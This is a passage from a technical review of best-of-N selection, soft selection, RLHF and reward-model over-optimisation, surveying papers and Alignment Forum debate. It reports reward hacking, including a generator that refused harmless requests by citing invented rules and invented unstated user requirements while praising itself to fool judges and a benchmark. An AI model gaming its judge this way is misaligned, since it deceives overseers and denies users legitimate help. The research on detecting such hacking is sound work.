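Soft best-of-N is a simpler way to weaken selection. It draws N candidates and returns candidate i with probability

exp(sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T),

where s is the critic's score and T is a temperature, separate from the one used to sample the text. At T = 0.2, it would return the four answers about the sky 63, 9, 23 and 5 per cent of the time. As T approaches zero the rule becomes ordinary best-of-N, and at a very high T it picks at random.

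*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to hedge against a critic's errors. With a very large pool, the rule gives the highest average score possible for a given KL divergence. Huang and colleagues consider KL divergence the wrong thing to limit. With scores between 0 and 1 and a temperature of 0.1, soft selection can make a rare answer up to about e^10, or 22,000, times as likely, while their own limit is 11 times. Simulating the ideal version of soft selection exactly could also take around 22,000 samples.

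Khalaf and colleagues also offer a proof about the shape of the curve of gold score against N. Under the title "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", it states that the curve either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. Despite the title, this would allow quality to rise forever, as well as to rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or only fall. The slope of the curve is the average, over the winners, of

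gold score × (1/N + ln u),

where u is the winner's percentile. The bracket is negative for low percentiles and positive for high ones. Since it changes sign only once as u rises, the proof concludes that the slope changes sign at most once as N rises.

That step fails in general because the bracket changes with N. For example, if the earlier critic overrates 1 per cent of answers but the top-scoring 0.01 per cent of all answers are good, best-of-N returns a good answer 83 per cent of the time at N = 14, about 5 per cent at N = 500 and 63 per cent at N = 10,000. The curve turns twice, even though the example meets every condition of the theorem. The formula of Gui and colleagues implies that the curve turns only once if quality rises with the score up to some percentile and falls beyond it. Quality may well usually follow this pattern, but that needs checking.

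HedgeTune, the paper's tuning method, estimates the turning point from a set of outputs with both critic scores and gold scores. It converts the critic scores to percentiles and solves for the N at which the slope is zero. For soft selection with a fixed N, it solves for the temperature at which critic score and gold score are uncorrelated among the answers the rule returns. If they are still positively correlated, a lower temperature would help. The method needs no access to the generator, and the developer calibrates only once, perhaps with an expensive reward model or LLM judge as the gold standard. If the curve might turn more than once, plotting all of it from the same data is safer.

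In an artificial test, the researchers drew 60,000 responses to one prompt and used a critic that was perfect except on the top 5 per cent, where higher scores meant lower quality. Once N reached about 50, soft selection at the best temperature gave a gold score about 10 per cent higher than ordinary best-of-N. A more realistic test used a 1.4-billion-parameter generator and small reward models trained on preferences from a larger one, with a quarter of the labels corrupted in some runs. In cases where the gold score for best-of-N rose and then fell, soft selection with a tuned temperature stayed at the peak. Picking at random worked best when the critic disagreed with the gold score throughout.

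Those tests used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, or about ten million responses, all with gold scores. Nobody could collect that many human ratings, so the results show what tuning can achieve with nearly complete information.

A second parameter makes tuning harder, so Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, in which the developer sets only the average N. For each question, the method sets N to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution, generates N candidates, and returns the one with the highest score. When scores are expressed as percentiles, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum needed to achieve the same average score. Like best-of-N, it can still overshoot if the average N is too high.

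### Counting wins instead of averaging scores

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (March 2026), Sriraman and Block reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N by changing how they measure the critic's error and what selection should achieve. They define pairwise error as the chance that the critic and the gold score disagree about which of two random outputs is better. If only one of them rates the outputs as tied, that counts as half a disagreement. The goal of selection is a high win rate against the original generator's outputs.

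If ε now stands for pairwise error, best-of-N falls short of a better generator's win rate by at most about

N × ε × ln(1/ε) + E.

Here E is the part of the better generator's output that cannot be matched without making some answers more than about N / ln(1/ε) times as likely as they are now. A larger N shrinks E but gives the critic's errors more influence. Sriraman and Block prove that every selection rule faces essentially the same trade-off in the worst case, so best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

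Too large an N still does harm. In a proposed variant that is easy to implement, the developer draws N candidates and returns one at random from the top N/M. With N = 100 and M = 5, the pick comes from the best 20. Drawing more samples locates the top fifth more precisely but never makes an answer more than about five times as likely as in ordinary sampling, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. By the critic's scores, a random pick from the top fifth beats an ordinary output 90 per cent of the time, against 83 per cent for best-of-5, which has the same limit of five but needs fewer samples.

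The overrated 1 per cent shows how much these rules can help. Suppose the overrated answers score 1, the good ones 0.9 and the ordinary bad ones 0. With a very large pool for the last three rules, and settings that suit the example, the results are:

| Rule | Good answers returned |
|---|---|
| Best-of-14, the best choice of N | 83% |
| Best-of-256 | 8% |
| Soft selection, T = 0.15 | 90% |
| Regularised rule of Huang and colleagues, β = 0.1 | 94% |
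| Random pick from the top fifth | 95% |

All three alternatives do better than best-of-N can, because good answers outnumber overrated ones near the top. But a random pick from the top 1 per cent would return an overrated answer every time, and so would the regularised rule with a β of 0.001. A rule can therefore perform poorly at every N even if its performance doesn't fall as N grows. The developer no longer has to worry about drawing too many samples, but has to find the right M, T or β.

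### Why both results can be true

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N is suboptimal for the average gold score, and Sriraman and Block prove that it is optimal for win rate. The two measures can rank selection rules differently. Suppose 99 per cent of a generator's answers are worth 1 point, 0.9 per cent are worth 2, and 0.1 per cent are worth 100. A rule that returns a 100-point answer one time in ten and a 1-point answer otherwise averages 10.9 points, but wins only 55 per cent of comparisons with the generator (counting ties as half). A rule that always returns a 2-point answer averages 2 points and wins 99 per cent. The cases in which Huang and colleagues show best-of-N to be suboptimal depend on rare outputs with large rewards, which hardly affect a win rate.

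A critic can also have a low error on one measure and a high error on another. Multiplying a perfect critic's scores by ten leaves every choice the same and the pairwise error at zero, but makes the squared error large. If nearly all answers have a quality between 0.50 and 0.51, a critic with random errors of 0.02 has a tiny squared error but orders pairs not much better than chance. A small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a good average gold score either, because it doesn't measure how much better one answer is than another.

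For answers that are either right or wrong, maximizing the average gold score is the same as maximizing the win rate, and the two papers agree that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal. For chat or creative writing, the choice between the two goals depends on what the developer cares about. Win rate seems more natural when the only evidence of quality is people's preferences between pairs. It seems a bad goal if a few answers could be disastrous, because a disastrous answer counts as just one loss.

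Neither guarantee is very informative about the critics developers have. If a reward model misorders a quarter of random pairs, as RAFT's roughly did when judged against human preferences, N × ε reaches 1 at N = 4, and for larger N the worst-case bound guarantees nothing. Best-of-64 often works anyway, because real errors are rarely concentrated at the top of the critic's score range. Sriraman and Block, whose paper contains proofs but no experiments, expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the dominant method wherever tuning can avoid a decline at large N.

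### Marking down unfamiliar answers

All of these rules use only the critic's scores, so they treat two answers with the same score alike, even if one resembles the critic's training data and the other is very different from it. Yu, Wu and Block (April 2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that limiting the whole distribution is too conservative. They instead lower the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar.

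Their method, caution, reverses a technique from reinforcement learning called curiosity, in which a program earns a bonus for reaching situations it predicts badly. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal features, before producing a score. The researchers train a small second network to predict these features, using answers that the generator wrote to ordinary training prompts. No one has to label the answers. The network predicts well on answers like those it has seen and badly on others, so its squared prediction error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The adjusted score is

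score − λ × prediction error,

and the system returns the candidate with the highest adjusted score. Here λ is the strength of the penalty. Measuring unfamiliarity takes about as much computation as scoring the answer in the first place.

In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers per question, with OASST as the critic. The predictor trained only on answers to GSM8K questions, so MATH-500 tested it on harder mathematics and BigBench-Hard on reasoning outside mathematics. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512:

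| Questions | Critic alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination was 9.6 points more accurate than the critic alone at N = 512. The paper's larger figure of 15.5 per cent is a relative gain, and it compares accuracy at caution's best N with the critic's accuracy at 512. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy rose steadily with N, but in their results it fell 1.5 points from its peak, much less than the critic's fall of nearly 8 points.

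On the two harder sets, ignoring the critic and returning the most familiar answer worked best. An accuracy of 1.7 per cent on BigBench-Hard is so low that OASST must have been giving high scores to some particular kind of wrong answer, and adding caution only partly corrected this. These results are better evidence for measuring familiarity than for combining it with a bad critic.

Part of Caution's benefit may come from penalising badly formatted answers. In one example from the paper, OASST ranked a wrong answer to a word problem first out of 1,000. The answer was long and detailed, but its final number didn't follow the marker that the instructions required. Caution moved it to 996th place. For another problem, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues think the missing format probably made the wrong answer look unfamiliar. If so, a few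 lines of code that reject badly formatted answers might achieve some of the same gain. Majority voting, which also favours typical answers, is another simple alternative to try first.

Other tests suggest that the method detects more than formatting. When the second network had to predict the features of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9 per cent, compared with 81.0 per cent for caution at its best setting in the same test. The predictor had to be fairly weak. Larger versions roughly halved the error on familiar answers but selected less accurately, scoring 78.4 to 80.2 per cent at N = 512, compared with 81.3 to 82.2 per cent for the small ones. A very good predictor apparently has low error on strange answers too, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

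The paper proves that caution beats best-of-N by a margin that grows with N, but the proof relies on strong assumptions, including that quality is a linear function of the features. The experiments all used questions with a right answer, where the usual kind of answer is often a good one. In fiction or research, an excellent answer may be unfamiliar, and the penalty would lower its score.

### Choosing N

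The formulas for the best N contain ε and C, or their pairwise equivalents, and a developer knows neither in advance. Estimating them would not settle the matter either, because the formulas describe only the worst case. What the developer needs is the quality of the answers that win at each N being considered. The quantities in this argument differ a good deal in how easy they are to measure:

| Quantity | What it takes to measure |
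|---|---|
| Win rate by the critic's own scores, and the upper limit on KL divergence | Only N |
| Spread of the critic's scores, and how often they tie | Samples and their scores |
| How unfamiliar the winners become as N grows | Samples and a trained predictor |
| Pairwise error | Human comparisons of random pairs |
| Squared error | Gold scores for random outputs, on the critic's scale |
| Quality of the winners at each N | Gold scores or comparisons for the winners only |

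The measurements in the first three rows need no gold score and cannot show whether quality is rising, but they can give a warning. If the winners at N = 256 are much longer or much less familiar than those at N = 16, the critic is choosing kinds of answers on which nobody has checked it. Caution has the same limitation, since its predictor needs no labels but choosing its penalty strength does. On GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 ranged from 72.5 to 81.0 per cent depending on the penalty strength.

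The approach in the last row needs relatively few human judgements. A developer can sample 256 answers to each of 200 prompts, score all 51,200 with the critic, and use the same pools to find the top-scoring answer for N = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. People then judge at most 1,000 answers. With 200 prompts, each measured success rate has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect a serious decline but too large to distinguish N = 16 from N = 20. The developer can also use these pools to compare values of M, T or β, with a few hundred more judgements for each setting.

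Reviewers also find a critic's faults much faster by judging the outputs it selects than by judging random ones. If one answer in a hundred is badly overrated, a random sample of 200 contains about two of them, which a reviewer could easily dismiss as noise. In a sample of 200 best-of-256 winners, more than 180 would be overrated.

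## What happens when a model is trained against a judge

Training on a critic's scores changes what the generator writes, while best-of-N only selects among answers from the unchanged generator. In December 2022, researchers on the Alignment Forum, a website about making AI systems do what people intend, argued over whether this difference makes training more dangerous. The discussion began with a post by Buck (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*. Buck wrote that RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) didn't seem worse to him than other ways of getting useful outputs from a model, such as generating 100 and having a second model pick the best.

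A commenter called davidad disagreed, arguing that human feedback is systematically wrong. For example, people approve of impressive-looking made-up answers more than of "I don't know". In the internet text that a model learns to predict, looking well reasoned is somewhat correlated with being right. He thought reinforcement learning breaks this correlation by rewarding the appearance, whereas filtering finished answers preserves it.

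Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, replied to Buck with a toy model of this argument. A generator mixes three abilities. One makes text both true and persuasive, another makes it only true, and the last makes it only persuasive. The critic measures persuasiveness alone, and training can change only the mix. Suppose the three start with equal weight, have average strengths of 1, 1 and 2, and vary with a standard deviation of 1:

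| Method | Average persuasiveness | Average truth |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Best of 36 | 2.0 | 1.17 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.0 | 0 |

Selecting a model's most persuasive answers yields more truthful ones, because the most persuasive answers tend to be those in which the ability that makes answers both truthful and persuasive was strong. Reinforcement learning reaches the same persuasiveness by relying entirely on a different ability, which makes answers more persuasive but no more truthful.

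Marks himself put little weight on the example. More selection never does harm in the example, but real critics have failed under best-of-N too. Paul Christiano, an early developer of RLHF, pointed out that the example's generator can't become both more truthful and more persuasive by changing its mix, so the bad result partly reflects its limited abilities. Training a flexible generator with a KL penalty of strength β would instead multiply each answer's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescale. Buck had made the same point to argue that such training is much like selection, but he wasn't satisfied with an argument that relied on the penalty. He concluded that which method goes wrong first depends on how the critic's scores relate to real quality.

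LawrenceC gave an example in which the KL penalty doesn't help. A model can produce a million ordinary sentences, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence that scores 100,000. Choosing at random among the sentences that score above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 tries. With a KL penalty, the coefficient β has to exceed roughly 7,200 to keep that sentence below half of the output. The best ordinary sentence is then only 1.4 per cent more likely than the worst, so training has almost no useful effect. Capping the scores would fix this problem.

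Several people doubted that selection was safe either. Erik Jenner suspected that it seems safer only because nobody filters hard enough to match a trained model's scores. Reinforcement learning regularly produces text that the original generator would write less than once in e^30, or about ten trillion, tries. LawrenceC agreed that nobody would draw that many samples, but added that "Best-of-exp(30) is not clearly safe either". Rohin Shah expected selection to have more trouble with extreme outputs, since training can find new ways of doing well while selection has to keep drawing stranger samples. Buck cited Gao and colleagues' finding that proxy and gold scores were related in similar ways under both methods. Jenner concluded that training could plausibly do worse than selection at the same score, because changing the parameters can destroy a correlation that choosing among samples preserves.

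A rare exploit can also do more damage in training than in best-of-n selection. Suppose one output in 100,000 contains a trick that earns the top score. Best-of-32 returns it on about three questions in 10,000, however many people use the system. A training run that draws a million samples will include about ten such outputs. Each time, the update makes the trick more likely on that prompt and, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, possibly on others. If the trick works on every prompt, training can spread it to nearly every answer.

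### One faulty verifier, used both ways

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, damaged a verifier and used it for both selection and training. The generator was OLMo-2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, and the questions came from GSM8K. The intact verifier was a program that compared the final answer with the answer key. Hou damaged it either by reversing a fixed share of its verdicts at random or by making it check only the answer's format.

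For selection, the untrained model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 questions. For training, Hou used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to one question and rewards each based on how its score compares with the group's. Training ran for 80 steps, each using 32 questions with eight answers per question. The intact verifier then graded one answer from the trained model to each of 1,319 test questions. Without selection or training, accuracy was 20.9 per cent on the selection questions and 18.3 per cent on the test questions.

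| Verifier | Best of 32 | Share of possible gain kept | One answer after training | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 77.2% | 100% | 44.4% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% | 57% | 42.1% and 45.9% | 91% and 106% |
| 30% reversed | 28.7% | 14% | – | 61% and 83% |
| 50% reversed | 21.1% | under 1% | – | – |
| Format only | 21.3% | under 1% | 26.0% and 22.5% | 30% and 16% |

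Where the table gives two training results, they come from separate runs. The intact verifier had only one run, so its 106 per cent is probably due to chance. The 30 per cent training runs have no test results, and their shares come from a separate set of validation questions.

Selection suffered more because a few reversed verdicts can decide the winner. Suppose only one of 32 answers is right. With 10 per cent of verdicts reversed, the verifier accepts about three of the 31 wrong answers along with the right one, and a random pick from the accepted answers is right 27 per cent of the time. In the experiment, a majority vote got 45.5 per cent, far more than the verifier got with 30 per cent of its verdicts reversed.

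Training averages over thousands of verdicts instead. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ε is the share of verdicts reversed, the average reward is

(1 − 2ε) × c + ε.

At ε = 0.1, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so training still pushes in the right direction, though the gap between them is smaller. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel this shrinkage exactly if every reward shrank by the same factor. Hou argues that it does, but random reversals also add spread. On a question that the generator gets right 20 per cent of the time, the gap after this division is about 1.8, compared with 2.5 without reversals. Adam, the algorithm that sets the size of each update, probably compensates for much of the remaining shrinkage.

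Much of the 26-point gain from training with the intact verifier may come from making the model less random. On the validation questions, the untrained model scored 21 per cent when sampled at a temperature of 1 but 42 per cent when it always took the most likely token. This could also explain why training on format alone raised accuracy at all. The validation comparison avoids this problem by taking the most likely token throughout, and it still shows that training tolerated noise well. After 60 steps, accuracy had risen from 42.3 per cent to 51.7 per cent with the intact verifier, 51.6 with 10 per cent of verdicts reversed, and 48.1 and 50.1 in the two runs with 30 per cent reversed.

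Randomly reversed verdicts give a generator nothing to exploit, because no way of writing a wrong answer reliably gets it accepted. The format check could be exploited, and the model trained on it got the format right 97 per cent of the time but answered at most 26 per cent of questions correctly. Selecting answers with the format check could do no better, because about 94 per cent of the untrained model's answers already had the right format, so nearly all candidates tied. Hou warns that a learned reward model, whose errors follow patterns, may behave differently from a program with random faults. The result also comes from a very small model and a short training run on school arithmetic.

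### Judges that learned from a better judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied learned judges with such patterns. (They are a different group from the one that built DeepSeek-GRM.) Like Gao and colleagues, they used a stronger critic in place of people. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers. The experiment had four stages:

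1. The gold judge rated responses to a wide range of requests from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples.
2. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict these ratings. Non-reasoning judges learned to output a rating directly. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning and rating. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for ratings close to the gold judge's.
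3. GRPO trained three generators against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, using about 117,000 new prompts. The generators were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, all already trained to follow instructions.
4. During training, the gold judge rated each generator's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

The reward was the judge's expected rating. Training against reasoning judges required a lot of compute. By default, a full run took about five days on 64 graphics processors, half of which ran only the judge.

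Every generator trained against a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. The training judge's ratings kept rising, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the gold judge's ratings eventually fell. A larger training judge delayed this decline and let the gold ratings peak higher, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

The gold ratings kept rising with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. They still declined with the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, but less than with its non-reasoning counterpart.

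A developer could not have predicted this from how well each judge matched the gold judge on a fixed test set. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 examples, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Result of training generators |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning, with checklists | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Gold rating kept rising |
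| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning at medium length | 86.0 | Smaller gains on average |
| 8B, reasoning not copied from gold judge | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Gold rating kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning not copied from gold judge | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning at short length | 79.9 | Worse reward hacking than at medium length |

The judge with the highest agreement, which received a checklist from the gold judge for each prompt, still failed. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge ranked sixth of eight in agreement but succeeded by the gold judge's measure. Longer reasoning helped among the 8-billion-parameter judges, which wrote about 43, 200 and 980 tokens at the short, medium and full lengths.

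The test set came from the same collection as the judges' training data, so its responses came from models that had never been optimised against these judges. Good agreement on such responses is weak evidence of how a judge will rate text from a generator trained for a thousand steps to score highly with that judge.

### High ratings for worthless answers

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the Llama generator trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same kind of deception throughout. The generator refused harmless requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, citing invented rules, and then added text that made the refusal look correct to a judge. The gold judge rated such answers highly, so its rising ratings did not mean that the answers were good.

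This was reward hacking, but a plot of proxy score against gold score would have shown no over-optimisation, because both scores rose. The researchers had already added rules against adversarial outputs to the judge's instructions after seeing some in a preliminary study. They tried several more versions of the instructions aimed at this trick, but the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, still missed it, even though OpenAI had trained it with such attacks in mind.

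Liu and colleagues conclude from their comparisons that a judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to be effective. A less flattering explanation is that a judge trained to reason like the gold judge may also pick up its weaknesses, so answers that exploit them get undeserved high scores from both. A non-reasoning judge has different weaknesses, and exploiting those doesn't raise the gold judge's scores. Both explanations fit the results. It would take human ratings of the answers to tell how much better, if at all, the reasoning judges were before deceptive answers became dominant.

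The deception also worked on a judge that had played no part in the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. These are some of the scores the researchers report, with other companies' models from 2025 for comparison:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
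| Llama 8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 8B, trained with a rating reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

The pairwise judge compared two answers at a time, and each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. Training took about six times as long as with a judge that rated single answers. The trained generator added requirements that the user had never stated and that its own answer happened to meet, and it repeatedly praised itself. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine and marked down the other answer for missing them.

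A small model therefore scored close to o3 despite being far less useful. A developer who checked it with a different judge, comparison method and set of prompts would have found nothing wrong without reading the answers. The two Qwen generators trained with rating judges didn't do as well on the benchmark, so this kind of training doesn't always produce such effective deception. Liu and colleagues suspect that the starting model explains the difference.

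### Length and style

If a judge favours long answers, a generator can raise its score by giving longer ones. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested for this preference using pairs of spoken answers that had equal ratings but different lengths. Every audio model used as a judge chose the longer answer significantly more often. The overall ranking of the systems stayed about the same, because only about 20 per cent of all pairs were ties of this kind and the bias didn't favour any one system.

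Some judges prefer shorter responses. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five judges on pairs in which one response was a longer version of the other. On a scale where zero means no preference, three of them, including a Llama model, favoured the longer version by 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude preferred the shorter version at −0.12. When the shorter response had been cut off and the longer one was more complete, all five chose the longer one at least 88 per cent of the time. A developer who corrects for a length preference without testing the judge could therefore make a judge like Claude worse.

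A bias that hardly affects a ranking of models can still have a large effect in training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Suppose eight answers are equally good, and the judge gives the four shorter ones 7.0 and the four longer ones 7.1. GRPO rescales these scores to −1 and +1, the same values it would produce if the judge had given 0 and 9. When length is the only difference affecting the scores within a group, it determines the whole update.

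Best-of-N would also return a long answer in this case, but never one longer than the generator already writes. If answers average 300 words with a standard deviation of 50, the longest of 16 averages about 390. Training can repeatedly shift the whole range upward. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model, which was trained on preference pairs rather than with GRPO, more than doubled the length of its answers in two rounds.

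Arena-Hard-V2 has an optional statistical correction for style. Without it, the Llama generator trained with a pairwise judge won more than 95 per cent of comparisons. With the correction, its scores fell to the 90.8 and 86.2 per cent given above. Style therefore explained some of the generator's success, but the correction did not account for the deception.

Changing the judge's instructions also gives mixed results. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, *Judging the Judges* found that having the judge reason first was the best single remedy for three of the judges. Swapping the order of the answers, a common way to cancel a preference for one position, made three judges less accurate by 6.5 to 11.1 points.

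### Accurate critics and useful teachers

Benchmarks for reward models mostly measure how often a critic picks the better of a few fixed responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) mostly uses one good response and three bad ones. The paper tested whether its scores predict success in use by having 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B, an open model, on seven sets of tasks. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average results across the seven sets. This is perhaps unsurprising, since choosing one of 16 fixed answers is very similar to choosing one of four.

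The results of training were much harder to predict. The researchers used PPO to train the same generator, which began with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks, with each of 17 reward models. Poor reward models gave poor results, but all those with benchmark scores between about 50 and 68 brought the generator to roughly the same level, near the 60.3 that DPO had reached with the same preference data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which had a different base model from the generator's or had been trained on a different set of prompts, did much worse. *RewardBench 2* therefore advises developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own generator instead of downloading the finished reward model.

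*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives one reason for the mismatch. During training, the critic scores only outputs of the generator being trained, while a benchmark usually contains responses from many other models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the resulting difference the "proxy gap". It reports that its own benchmark of individual users' preferences tracks both best-of-N and PPO results better than other benchmarks do.

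Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found a weak connection between a reward model's accuracy and the gain from training with it, even when they measured accuracy on the training prompts. They trained four small generators with 13 reward models each and measured the gain using a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. They also devised a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes about responses the reward model scores below the generator's average, because training makes those responses rarer anyway. This version usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

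Their explanation is that some of a critic's errors do no harm in reinforcement learning and some even help. In a simplified model, training raises an answer's logit, the number that determines its probability, at the rate

probability × (reward − average reward).

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1 per cent, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10 per cent, and everything else has a reward of −1. The mediocre answer's logit then rises 89 times as fast as the best one's. Shang and colleagues prove that training can get stuck near the mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. A critic that gave the mediocre answer −1 instead would get the generator to the best answer sooner, although any accuracy test would count that score as a mistake.

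A similar effect appeared when a model was trained to meet two requirements at once, where a requirement might be to start every response with a verb. When one requirement was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each sometimes taught the model only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could teach both. In other cases partial credit worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed, so neither is a safe default.

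In the same theory, Shang and colleagues prove that wrong rewards for rare outputs, such as rare exploits, have little effect on training, but only for a limited time. The longer the training, the rarer those outputs have to be for the proof to hold, and the maximum frequency it allows shrinks exponentially. That would fit the slow start and sudden rise in Liu and colleagues' experiment, though nobody has tested the connection.

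### Fine-tuning on selected answers

All the new training results in this section come from reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues used GRPO, as did Hou. The *RewardBench 2* experiments used PPO, and Shang and colleagues used GRPO and a related algorithm, RLOO. None of these studies fine-tuned a generator on answers selected by a faulty judge. The closest test was Hou's version of GRPO that reinforced only successful answers. It scored within a few points of the other versions, but it used an intact verifier, not a faulty one.

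For fine-tuning on selected answers, the evidence is what earlier projects happened to record, such as the reward models that exaggerated Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT. Arithmetic suggests that a single round should be safer than a long reinforcement learning run. Take again the trick that appears in one output in 100,000 and always gets the top score. If fine-tuning copies the best of 32 exactly each time, its share of the generator's output grows as follows:

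| Rounds of best-of-32 | Outputs containing the trick |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 28% |
| 4 | over 99.9% |

In practice, the trick might spread more slowly than this, or faster if the generator learns it from a few examples and applies it to new prompts. Davidad's argument for filtering applies only in part. The selected answers still have whatever connection the generator gave them between looking good and being good, but the fine-tuned model may imitate their appearance better than their quality.

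RogerDearnaley, another commenter on Buck's post, suggested applying the reward to text written by people or by a weaker model. A very capable generator then could not influence the judge. But the feedback would cover less of what that generator writes, so training would probably require more feedback.

Working in rounds helps in practice because training stops between them, so before each update a reviewer can read the complete set of answers the generator is about to imitate. In the example above, a reviewer who read 300 of the generator's ordinary outputs after two rounds would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the trick at least once.

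## Changing the critic as the generator changes

Training moves a generator's outputs away from those its critic was trained on, so a critic that was reliable at the start can become unreliable. The rules for limiting over-selection at inference leave the critic unchanged and use its scores more cautiously. Since 2023, several groups have instead tried to make the critic harder to exploit.

Researchers began by using more than one critic. An ensemble is a group of reward models that learn from the same preferences but start from different random numbers. If they disagree about an output, at least one must be wrong. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose three reward models each give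 a plain answer 0.6, but give a strange one 0.4, 0.5 and 1.2. Taking the average selects the strange answer, by 0.7 to 0.6. Taking the lowest score selects the plain one, by 0.6 to 0.4, as does subtracting twice the variance from the average, by 0.6 to about 0.45. Coste and colleagues note that averaging doesn't stop a generator from exploiting one faulty member, while taking the lowest score works as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the output.

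The critics in an ensemble often all overrate the same answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation in both reinforcement learning and selection, but that several kinds of reward hacking survived because all the reward models made similar errors. If three critics each independently overrated a random 1 per cent of answers, all three would overrate the same answer only once in a million. But if they all overrate the same 1 per cent, taking the lowest score does not correct the error. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, and few developers could afford to repeat it just to get a better critic.

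### Lowering the scores of the winners

Best-of-N tends to find a critic's overrated outputs, which makes it useful for finding training examples. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and then fine-tune it in a loop:

1. Draw N outputs for each prompt from a fixed generator, and find the one the current reward model scores highest.
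2. Adjust the reward model to lower the winner's score, while still predicting the human preferences in the original dataset.
3. Return to step 1 with the adjusted reward model, which may now pick different winners.

The quantity that this loop minimises is

(average score of winners − average score of reference outputs) + β × prediction loss,

where the prediction loss measures how badly the reward model predicts the human preferences, and β sets how much that matters. The reference outputs come from the generator without selection. If the loop didn't subtract their score, the reward model could shrink the first term just by lowering every score equally.

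The human comparisons keep the reward model from lowering scores that the data support. If annotators consistently preferred accurate summaries, lowering the scores of accurate summaries would raise the prediction loss. But if a summary scores highly because of a feature that no comparison tested, the reward model can lower its score with almost no increase in that loss. Adversarial training of this kind is often unstable because two networks keep adjusting to each other's changes. Xu and colleagues avoid that problem by using best-of-N as the adversary, so only the reward model is trained.

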